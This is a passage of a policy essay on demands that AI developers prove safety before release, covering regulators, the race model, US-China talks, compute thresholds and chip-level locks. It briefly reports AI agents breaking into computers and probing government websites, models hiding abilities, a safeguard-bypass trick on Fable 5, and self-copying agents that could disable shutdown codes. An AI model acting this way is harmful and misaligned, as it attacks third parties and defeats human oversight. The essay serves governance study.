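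Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, asked for something similar in his 2023 Senate testimony and suggested the FDA's weighing of costs and benefits as a possible model. He says the White House has since introduced some testing before release, but without the independence, openness or legal force he wants. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called for a comparable international body coordinated by the United States. The Economist notes that existing tests rarely examine how readily a model ignores instructions or hides its abilities, so Hassabis's body would have to develop much of its own testing.

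Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, wants developers to have to convince a federal regulator that a model is safe, as drug companies must for a drug. In Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*, he says this takes a drug company "about $1 billion worth of work" and is the least we should have for AI. Russell's 2023 proposal starts with lighter requirements. The government would license providers and keep a register of systems, hardware and possibly large training runs. Russell pointed out that an American restaurant needs about ten permits, yet some 50,000 new restaurants open every year.

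All of these plans would allow trained networks. Hinton's plan and the later stage of Hassabis's are burden-of-proof rules, but neither has said what failure rate would be low enough or whether test results would count as proof. Depending on the answers, their plans could be as demanding as Russell's critics fear or little stricter than what companies already do.

An expensive approval process could also work against assurable designs. A cost of $1 billion would be about 5% of OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025, but more than 100 times what Guide Labs, the maker of the readable model Steerling-8B, has raised. Hassabis's plan would spare such companies this expense until their models reached the frontier.

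## Whether a demand for proof amounts to a halt, and who would bear it

Under Hinton's plan, a developer that can't convince the regulator can't release its model. Critics of such rules say that if none of the leading systems could pass, a burden-of-proof rule would amount to a ban, and a country that adopted it alone would give its rivals the lead in AI. But even if the rule did amount to a ban, nobody would gain a lead if every developer observed it.

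### Russell's answers

With "so be it" in 2023, Russell accepted that some systems might never reach the market. He sounded milder in early 2026, when he told Sinha that "it could be a very short moratorium," since a company that developed safe general-purpose AI tomorrow could go ahead with it. On this view, the halt lasts until developers produce evidence of safety.

His other remarks in the interview suggest the halt would be long. He asked what chance of human extinction people should tolerate, and mentioned one in a million and one in a trillion. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that the risk is below one in a million would take three million trials without a catastrophe, so testing can't supply the evidence. He also thinks systems built the way companies build them now are "never going to be safe".

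A narrower rule would have the same effect. Russell would start by requiring companies to give convincing evidence in advance that their systems won't do a few plainly unacceptable things, such as breaking into other computers. He said companies couldn't do this, because they probably don't know how to prevent such behaviour. He therefore accepts that his rule would halt the present kind of AI, but denies that it would halt all AI. How reassuring this is depends on the alternatives, and nobody has one ready for general-purpose work.

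He also complains that he has heard companies say outright that if they can't work out how to comply, the public may not protect itself. This is his wording, and the companies would surely put it differently. He is right that a developer's inability to comply is no argument against a rule. No regulator would approve an aircraft because its maker couldn't show that it was safe to fly. But this point doesn't address the objections that the lost benefits would outweigh the danger, or that another country would build the same system anyway.

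In 2023, Russell proposed taking misbehaving systems off the market, which would not require proof in advance. He expected this to push developers into research on making AI predictable and controllable. If behaviour in tests counted, the policy could have taken some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models off sale after the break-ins of 2026, even though it sounds far short of a halt.

His main rule covers deployment and sale, so a developer could keep training a model it wasn't allowed to sell. American companies would keep their technical lead for a while, but they would lose the revenue that pays for the next model. A Chinese model would need the same proof before anyone could sell it in the United States, so American companies wouldn't lose their home market to Chinese competitors. They would lose sales abroad, and American users would go without the unproven models.

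A country with no leading developer has even less to fear from going first because it has no lead to lose. According to The Straits Times' *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says*, Russell told a Paris conference in February 2026 that such "middle powers" are open to stricter regulation. Their citizens would still have to go without the products.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

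The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025, would stop development as well as sales. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports building it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Russell, Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories.

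The signatories disagree about what they signed. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". News coverage such as Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also described it as a call for a ban.

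Russell's reading is hard to reconcile with the text of the Statement, which uses the word "prohibition" and would make a developer wait for public support even after proving its system safe. In that respect the Statement is stricter than his 2023 rule. It is also much narrower, because it applies only to systems that outperform everyone, so companies could go on selling today's chatbots without proving anything.

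The institute published a poll of Americans with the Statement. In the poll, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have subtracted 5 from 100, which counts everyone without an opinion as an opponent. The 64% is the better figure, though it comes from an organisation that campaigns for the prohibition.

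### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a well-known mathematical model of the fear of going first. In it, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and *µ* equally likely. Each team then chooses its level of precautions *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.

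The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

In an example with two developers, A in the United States and B in China, *µ* and *e* both equal 1. Neither developer knows how capable anyone is, and both start with the same precautions *s*. If A cuts its precautions by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*. A win is worth *s*, so A gains *s* × *ε*. But A would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier by *ε*, so it loses *ε*/2. A therefore benefits from cutting whenever *s* is above ½. Both developers end up at ½, and the chance of disaster is 50%. In general, for *n* developers, *s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

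The table adds some cases that Armstrong and colleagues did not calculate, including a rule that binds only A.

| Case | A's precautions | B's precautions | A succeeds safely | B succeeds safely | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both take full precautions | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| A cuts first | 0.8 | 1 | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Both have cut as far as it pays | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
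| A must be fully safe, B doesn't react | 1 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 43.75% | 43.75% |
| A must be fully safe, B reacts | 1 | 0.82 | 33% | 54% | 12% |

Both developers would do better if they both took full precautions, but then either could gain by being the first to cut them. If a law requires A to take full precautions and B carries on as before, A's chance of success halves and the risk of disaster hardly falls, as critics of a one-sided rule expect.

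But B would have a reason to take more care, because a fully cautious A is less likely to win. Against such an A, B wins with probability 1 − *s*²/2, so its chance of a safe success is *s* − *s*³/2, which is highest when *s* is about 0.82. At that level, the risk of disaster falls to 12%, and A is more likely to succeed than it was in the unrestrained race. In this example, a one-sided rule helps even the country that adopts it, provided that its rival believes the rule will last.

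The risk depends heavily on the assumptions. With five developers instead of two, it would be 80%. If A and B each considered the other's success half as good as their own, the risk would be zero. If they could see each other's capabilities, the risk would rise to 67%, because the leader could then take precautions only as large as its lead without falling behind, and that lead averages a third.

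In the model, any team can have complete safety if it accepts the loss of speed. Russell claims that nobody knows how to build a safe system by current methods at any speed. If he is right, a demand for proof takes A out of the race. In the model, B would then take full precautions because it has nobody left to beat, but a real B might not know how. So the model, though informative about proof that slows a team down, is of little use if proof is impossible.

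Armstrong and colleagues also leave out differences in enmity between teams, uncertainty about outcomes, and any change in the race over time. The model has no government either, and in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper with one of its authors, a reader suggested adding a regulator. The model also assumes that someone wins. The blogger Scott Alexander questions this in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He writes that Thomas Edison may have won the race for electricity and got rich, but the balance of power didn't change and every developed country now has electricity. If AI turns out like that, finishing second does little harm.

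### How much of its lead the United States would lose

In late 2025, Alexander estimated how far safety rules would set back the United States in its competition with China. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from the premise that the United States has ten times China's computing power, which he equates with a lead of one to two years. In the laws he considers, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the most expensive requirement is testing whether a model could cause mass casualties. METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models, do similar work on budgets that he puts at $5 million and $15 million a year.

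If the tests cost a large company $25 million and its next model cost $25 billion to train, the tests would add 0.1% to the cost. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay make the true figure about ten times higher, or 1%. He allows another 1% for what campaigners may ask for next, such as outside audits. The advantage would then fall from 10 times to 10 ÷ 1.02, or about 9.8. Selling China advanced chips would reduce it far more. According to projections he cites, the United States would add only about twice as much computing power as China in 2026 with such sales, compared with 10 to 31 times as much without them, depending on how much smuggling continues.

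Rohit Krishnan, another blogger, accepts most of these premises in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* but thinks the 1–2% is far too low. He argues that a company can't keep safety work separate from everything else, so the work slows every decision. He points to Facebook, where about 2,000 of 80,000 employees (2.5%) work in the legal department, and thinks they slow the business by much more than 2.5%. He doesn't measure the slowdown, and he grants that the lawyers also prevent enough harm for Facebook to think them worth having.

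By Alexander's own figures, the cost estimate would have to be far too low for the extra cost to erase a lead of one to two years. If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, an extra cost of 2% causes a delay of about three to six days. If the true cost is ten times higher, at 20%, the delay is one to two months. Krishnan's slowdown could do more damage because it accumulates. A company that works 10% more slowly loses more than a month every year, though at that rate a lead of one to two years would still last 10 to 20 years.

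A few months would matter only in a close race in which AI soon begins to improve itself. Krishnan regards that as one of several open questions. He lists five uncertain factors, including how fast AI advances and how soon China catches up, and divides each into four levels, which gives 1,024 possible futures. He had Anthropic's Claude assign the probabilities and doesn't claim they are accurate. He writes that a country that loses the race ends up like Europe if AI stays an ordinary technology, but that "losing is forever" if AI becomes godlike. One reader doubted that losing would be permanent even then, because a rival that starts a few months later but improves faster could still overtake the leader.

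Neither man was estimating the effect of a rule that no current system could pass. The length of a halt matters far more than the cost of tests. By Alexander's conversion, a one-year halt in the United States alone would use up between half and all of its lead over China. He says most people who want a full pause want a mutual one, under a treaty with China. He also admits that fear of China could become a good reason to oppose strict rules, most likely in the 2030s, when China may have solved its chip shortage.

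### What companies did in 2026

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen AI organisations with published safety policies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compare their risks with those of rival models. OpenAI's policy lets it weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, as long as doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. The researchers object that a company can rarely check a rival's safeguards, and that some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of people using any weakly protected model. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company telling a regulator that it should be allowed to relax its safety standards because a competitor had killed more people.

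Anthropic had also promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The leader in the race model behaves the same way when developers can see each other's capabilities.

Many people inside the companies dislike this position. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support international work on ways to slow down together. In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Gilman reports Russell as saying that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and Demis Hassabis have both said they would stop if everyone else did.

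Some companies then paused parts of their work on their own. OpenAI paused training of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, for just over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 was listed on ARC Prize's results page.

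These pauses are evidence against the claim that no company can ever slow down alone, but they are weak evidence that a company could withstand a halt lasting until it could supply proof. Two weeks is only 2 to 4% of the lead that Alexander estimates, and the companies decided for themselves when they were ready to resume.

On 12 September Amodei called for a longer delay in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that the industry should slow the growth of AI's abilities whenever safeguards can't keep up. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk. He had seen little sense in such proposals in 2023, when models could not yet act coherently on their own or carry out serious cyberattacks. An extra year or two is about the size of the whole American lead, so it makes sense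 that he wants companies and countries to slow down together. He asked for exemptions from competition law so that rival companies could coordinate.

Sam Altman agreed that the industry needs to "pace the frontier" and promised, as Amodei had, to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. He didn't think companies had to wait for an exemption or a new law. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis called the essay the "right path forward". Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent auditors but warned against letting a handful of organisations control the technology. David Sacks, an investor and a prominent opponent of AI safety rules, questioned Amodei's motives. None of this amounts to the agreement Amodei and Hassabis had said they would need before stopping.

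### Washington and Beijing

Gilman reports that the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable model three days after its release because it could carry out cyberattacks, and that the government lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later. So a government can briefly stop a product without ending its industry. Russell told Gilman that the White House had begun discussing FDA-style rules with AI companies, which he thought would have been unthinkable six months earlier. He also said that the head of one AI company, whom he didn't name, expects governments to act only after a Chernobyl-scale disaster.

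President Trump has since come out against new restrictions that might slow AI development. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reported that he took this position before his September summit with Xi Jinping, but said the authorities could step in when necessary. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported that China had dismissed the American call as a "Cold War tactic". Each side can therefore cite the other as a reason not to slow down.

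At the summit, the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official versions, which are almost identical, though the U.S. version uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese version uses "AI". Arab48 notes that the White House document doesn't specify who will run the channel or which incidents it covers.

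In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the summit's modest results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He says the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

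In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US-China AI dialogue now existed. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Common tests would make it easier for them to adopt the same burden-of-proof rule, and sharing that rule would remove the fear of going first. But nothing they have announced commits either government to holding back a model that fails.

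## Whether a demand for proof could be enforced

Even if the United States and China promised to hold back any model not shown to be safe, each would want to know whether the other was keeping its promise. To enforce a burden-of-proof rule, at home or under a treaty, a government has to find out who is training powerful systems, judge the evidence that those systems are safe, and stop any system whose evidence falls short. Governments can already do each of these to some extent, but finding the systems gets harder as training gets cheaper.

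### Finding large training runs

Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. A government with influence over these companies could track new chips from the factory onwards.

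Large data centres are also hard to hide. Ten thousand of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling towers or large chillers. They fit into about 2,000 square metres, and few American commercial buildings of that size have a cooling tower, so one that does stands out in satellite pictures. One program for spotting data centres in such pictures found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A thousand chips are easier to hide because they need only the kind of chiller found on a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred fit in a 12-metre container.

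Public records leave gaps even for large sites. According to figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, but have located the buildings for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore can't rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though intelligence agencies may be able to find more than public records show.

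Regulators use this visibility to apply a *compute threshold*, such as the EU's 10²⁵ operations or California's 10²⁶, above which a model carries extra duties. A training run's total is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each performs per second and the length of the run in seconds. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 29,000 of them reach 10²⁶ in 100 days. Developers report these totals themselves, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to check them.

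People who want a treaty disagree widely about where to set the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals that include a specific limit. The strictest would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor any cluster larger than about 16 H100s, while two others would allow runs up to 10²⁷ operations.

### How cheaper training erodes a threshold

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing. If the computing required falls by a factor of *g* every year, a capability that once took *C* operations takes *C*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. The table starts from 10²⁶ operations and shows how many H100s it would take to finish in 100 days.

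| | Operations | H100s | Power | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29 MW | A building with unusually large cooling equipment |
| After three years, falling threefold a year | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,070 | 1.1 MW | Chillers like a supermarket's |
| After three years, falling sixfold a year | 4.6 × 10²³ | 134 | 0.13 MW | One or two shipping containers |

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This means it falls about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that the fall was about fourfold a year. Sixfold is slightly above these estimates, but they are old enough that the current rate could be higher.

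Developers can also get around a threshold. Ansari describes how a company could train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use it to train a smaller model that stays under the threshold. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, typically takes less than 1% of the original computing. A customer could also split one training run of 5.8 × 10²³ operations into 58 pieces of 10²² and spread them over several cloud companies, none of which would see the whole run. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though the leading models are probably far larger.

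A regulator can keep lowering the threshold, but the rule will then cover more universities and ordinary businesses. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the tracking of new chips to remain more effective, because inspectors follow each chip individually, even if a dangerous training run needs only a few. They expect searches for chips that are already hidden to fail first.

### Models that anyone can download

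Finding the developer in time matters most with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its capabilities index, compared with its earlier estimate of three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports wider gaps for some skills, with six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

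Suppose a regulator kept a leading closed model off the market for a year while its developer looked for a proof. If the gaps between closed and open-weight models persisted, people could download an equally capable model well before the year was over, unless the rule also stopped open-weight developers. An American rule alone would not be enough, because GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model for cyber capabilities, comes from the Chinese company Z.ai. The regulator would also have to act before release, because nobody can recall a model once other people have copies.

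### Judging the evidence

If a developer submits a proof, checking it is easier for the regulator than finding it was for the developer. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) explain in *Provably safe systems* that finding a proof means searching an enormous number of possible texts, while checking one means reading a single text. Suppose a proof is 100 symbols long and each symbol has two possible values. A blind search would have 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, or about 10³⁰, but the checker would read only 100 symbols. If the developer can split the problem into two parts with proofs of 50 symbols each, the search shrinks to 2 × 2⁵⁰ candidates, or about 2 × 10¹⁵. Tegmark and Omohundro hope AI will find proofs this way.

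A program that checks proofs can be very short. One for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, has 300 lines of code, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. A regulator could therefore check a proof that was very expensive for the developer to find, and outside experts could inspect every line of the checker.

This advantage disappears when the evidence consists of test results, as it does for today's leading models. The regulator then has to repeat the tests or trust the developer. In an essay for the American think tank IFP, Ammann and Dalrymple point out that a regulator also can't be confident that the developer tested the model it is selling, or left the model unchanged afterwards. They want AI chips to supply evidence on such points.

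Making proofs easy to check also doesn't settle who approves the specification and the world model. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the program and the proof, but not the checker. People would write the specification with AI's help. Society would agree on the safety standards, as it does for medicines, and formal rules such as voting procedures would control later changes. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that designing these arrangements would take enormous work.

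The regulator can't leave the specification to the developer, who could choose one that is easy to satisfy, such as a sorting specification met by a routine that always returns an empty list. A regulator that writes specifications itself needs experts in every field it covers. It can reuse a specification for later applicants, but a mistake in it would affect every product that passed. Some requirements are simple. Tegmark and Omohundro think it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, and the world model for such a proof is mainly a description of the computer. For a power grid, the regulator would need the operator's engineers to help write the world model, and nobody knows how to write one for a general assistant.

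### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that night to be sure of complying. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known use of American export controls for such a purpose.

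Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the department that users could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it knew of only a narrow trick, asking Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws without any trick. Anthropic suspected that no developer could make safeguards impossible to bypass, and warned that requiring this of everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It still wanted the government to have a legal power to block unsafe models through a transparent process.

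The government lifted the export controls in stages. Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote on 26 June that trusted partners could use Mythos 5 again. About 100 organisations regained access. On 30 June he withdrew the controls, and Anthropic began restoring Fable the next day. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 remained limited to vetted American organisations.

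Lutnick said his department had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports. In a letter quoted in Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity.

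A state can therefore cut off public access to a leading model within hours, without special hardware, if a company under its jurisdiction controls that access. The case is much weaker evidence about a long ban, because the controls lasted only 18 days and open-weight models trail the leading ones by four months.

The episode was also a poor test of a burden-of-proof rule. Anthropic says the order gave no specific details of the government's concern, and the settlement relied partly on promises about future conduct. The company was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. If the government doesn't publish its criteria, outsiders can't easily tell whether safety alone decided such a case.

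### Chips that demand a proof

A letter to the developer can't stop a model that thousands of people have downloaded. In ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, an interview published by Estonia's public broadcaster, Russell therefore calls for chipmakers to build in a safety lock that users can't remove. He also wants a cryptographic shutdown code that a dangerous AI agent can't break, disable or delete when it copies itself.

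Tegmark and Omohundro propose the strictest version of this demand, in which powerful chips would run only proof-carrying code, the technique from Russell's 2023 testimony. Someone who downloaded a dangerous model would then have no powerful chip to run it on. AI would discover useful algorithms, write them as ordinary programs and prove that the programs meet the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that these programs will generally not be neural networks, whose workings seem too messy to verify. Developers could still use trained networks for research but would mostly have to stop deploying them. This is much stricter than Omohundro's later proposal for gatekeepers.

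Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance from replacing neural networks with code. They think networks are exceptionally good at learning, but that once a network has found a good algorithm, ordinary code can run it just as efficiently. This is plausible for a sorting routine, but nobody has turned a leading chatbot into verified code. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an AI might need human-level intelligence before it could express everything it knows as code, which some researchers would consider too late. They also say that some components of their plan don't exist yet.

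### Licences, and how soon chips could enforce them

A simpler lock would check for a licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip with many small security blocks, each controlling a basic function such as addition. Each block has a counter that starts at zero when the chip powers up, rises when the chip receives a valid licence, and drops by one with each authorised operation. The block works only while its counter is above zero. If a regulator issued a week's allowance at a time, a chip running at full speed would stop within a week of losing its licence. To bypass the lock, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control.

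Ansari reports a design with 10,000 such blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each. Together they would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. This lock can enforce a regulator's decision, but it doesn't examine the program, so someone still has to judge the safety evidence.

Ansari rates 20 hardware-related methods by how close they are to use. The table shows some of them.

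| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres, controlling chip exports | Usable now |
| Checking a chip's location with software | Near-term, needs engineering |
| Counting operations on the chip, built-in off-switches, proving how a developer trained a model | Needs research, no working prototypes |
| Requiring several governments to approve a training run cryptographically | Speculative |

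Location checks are fairly simple because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip answers a coded message from a known server within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of that server. A network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million over several years.

The Future of Life Institute has helped build an open-source demonstration of using hardware to control who uses an AI model. It relies on SGX, a protected area inside Intel processors. Ansari notes that researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack SGX, and that the equivalent protection on Nvidia's H100 doesn't yet work across many chips at once, as training a leading model would require.

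Ansari cites estimates that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to get into wide use, or five and a half to eight years in all. Chips already sold would not have the controls. If the computing needed for a fixed capability kept falling threefold a year, then after five and a half years about 70 old H100s could do in 100 days what takes 29,000 now. Nobody knows whether progress will continue at that rate for that long, but a government relying on on-chip controls would also have to find or retire a great many old chips.

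Owners could also tamper with the locks. A government laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but Ansari thinks altering thousands one by one is economically implausible. He worries more about someone planting a secret weakness during design or manufacture. He thinks it would be enough for tampering to leave traces that inspectors could find, just as nuclear inspectors look for signs of interference.

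Ansari objects to remote disabling mainly on political grounds. A country that could switch off chips abroad would have power over every country that imports them, and an oppressive government could misuse the same control at home. Monitoring what chips do could also expose private data and trade secrets. Some researchers suggest requiring a majority of governments to approve certain operations, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

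The US Congress has so far preferred tracking chips to disabling them. In May 2025 Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster planned a bill to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft Chip Security Act avoided mandatory kill switches, left out consumer hardware, and put off stronger enforcement until after further study.

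The chip industry's trade association called even chip tracking "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Foster, the lawmaker, Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. A regulator that demands proof could face the same uncertainty about whether companies can comply as with Chrysler in the 1970s.

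The Chip Security Act is meant to keep chips out of China, and it doesn't require anyone to show that the programs running on them are safe. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, Maggie Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. It had not yet become law. Nvidia meanwhile announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March, which would let the Commerce Department accept periodic inspections instead of location signals. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand.
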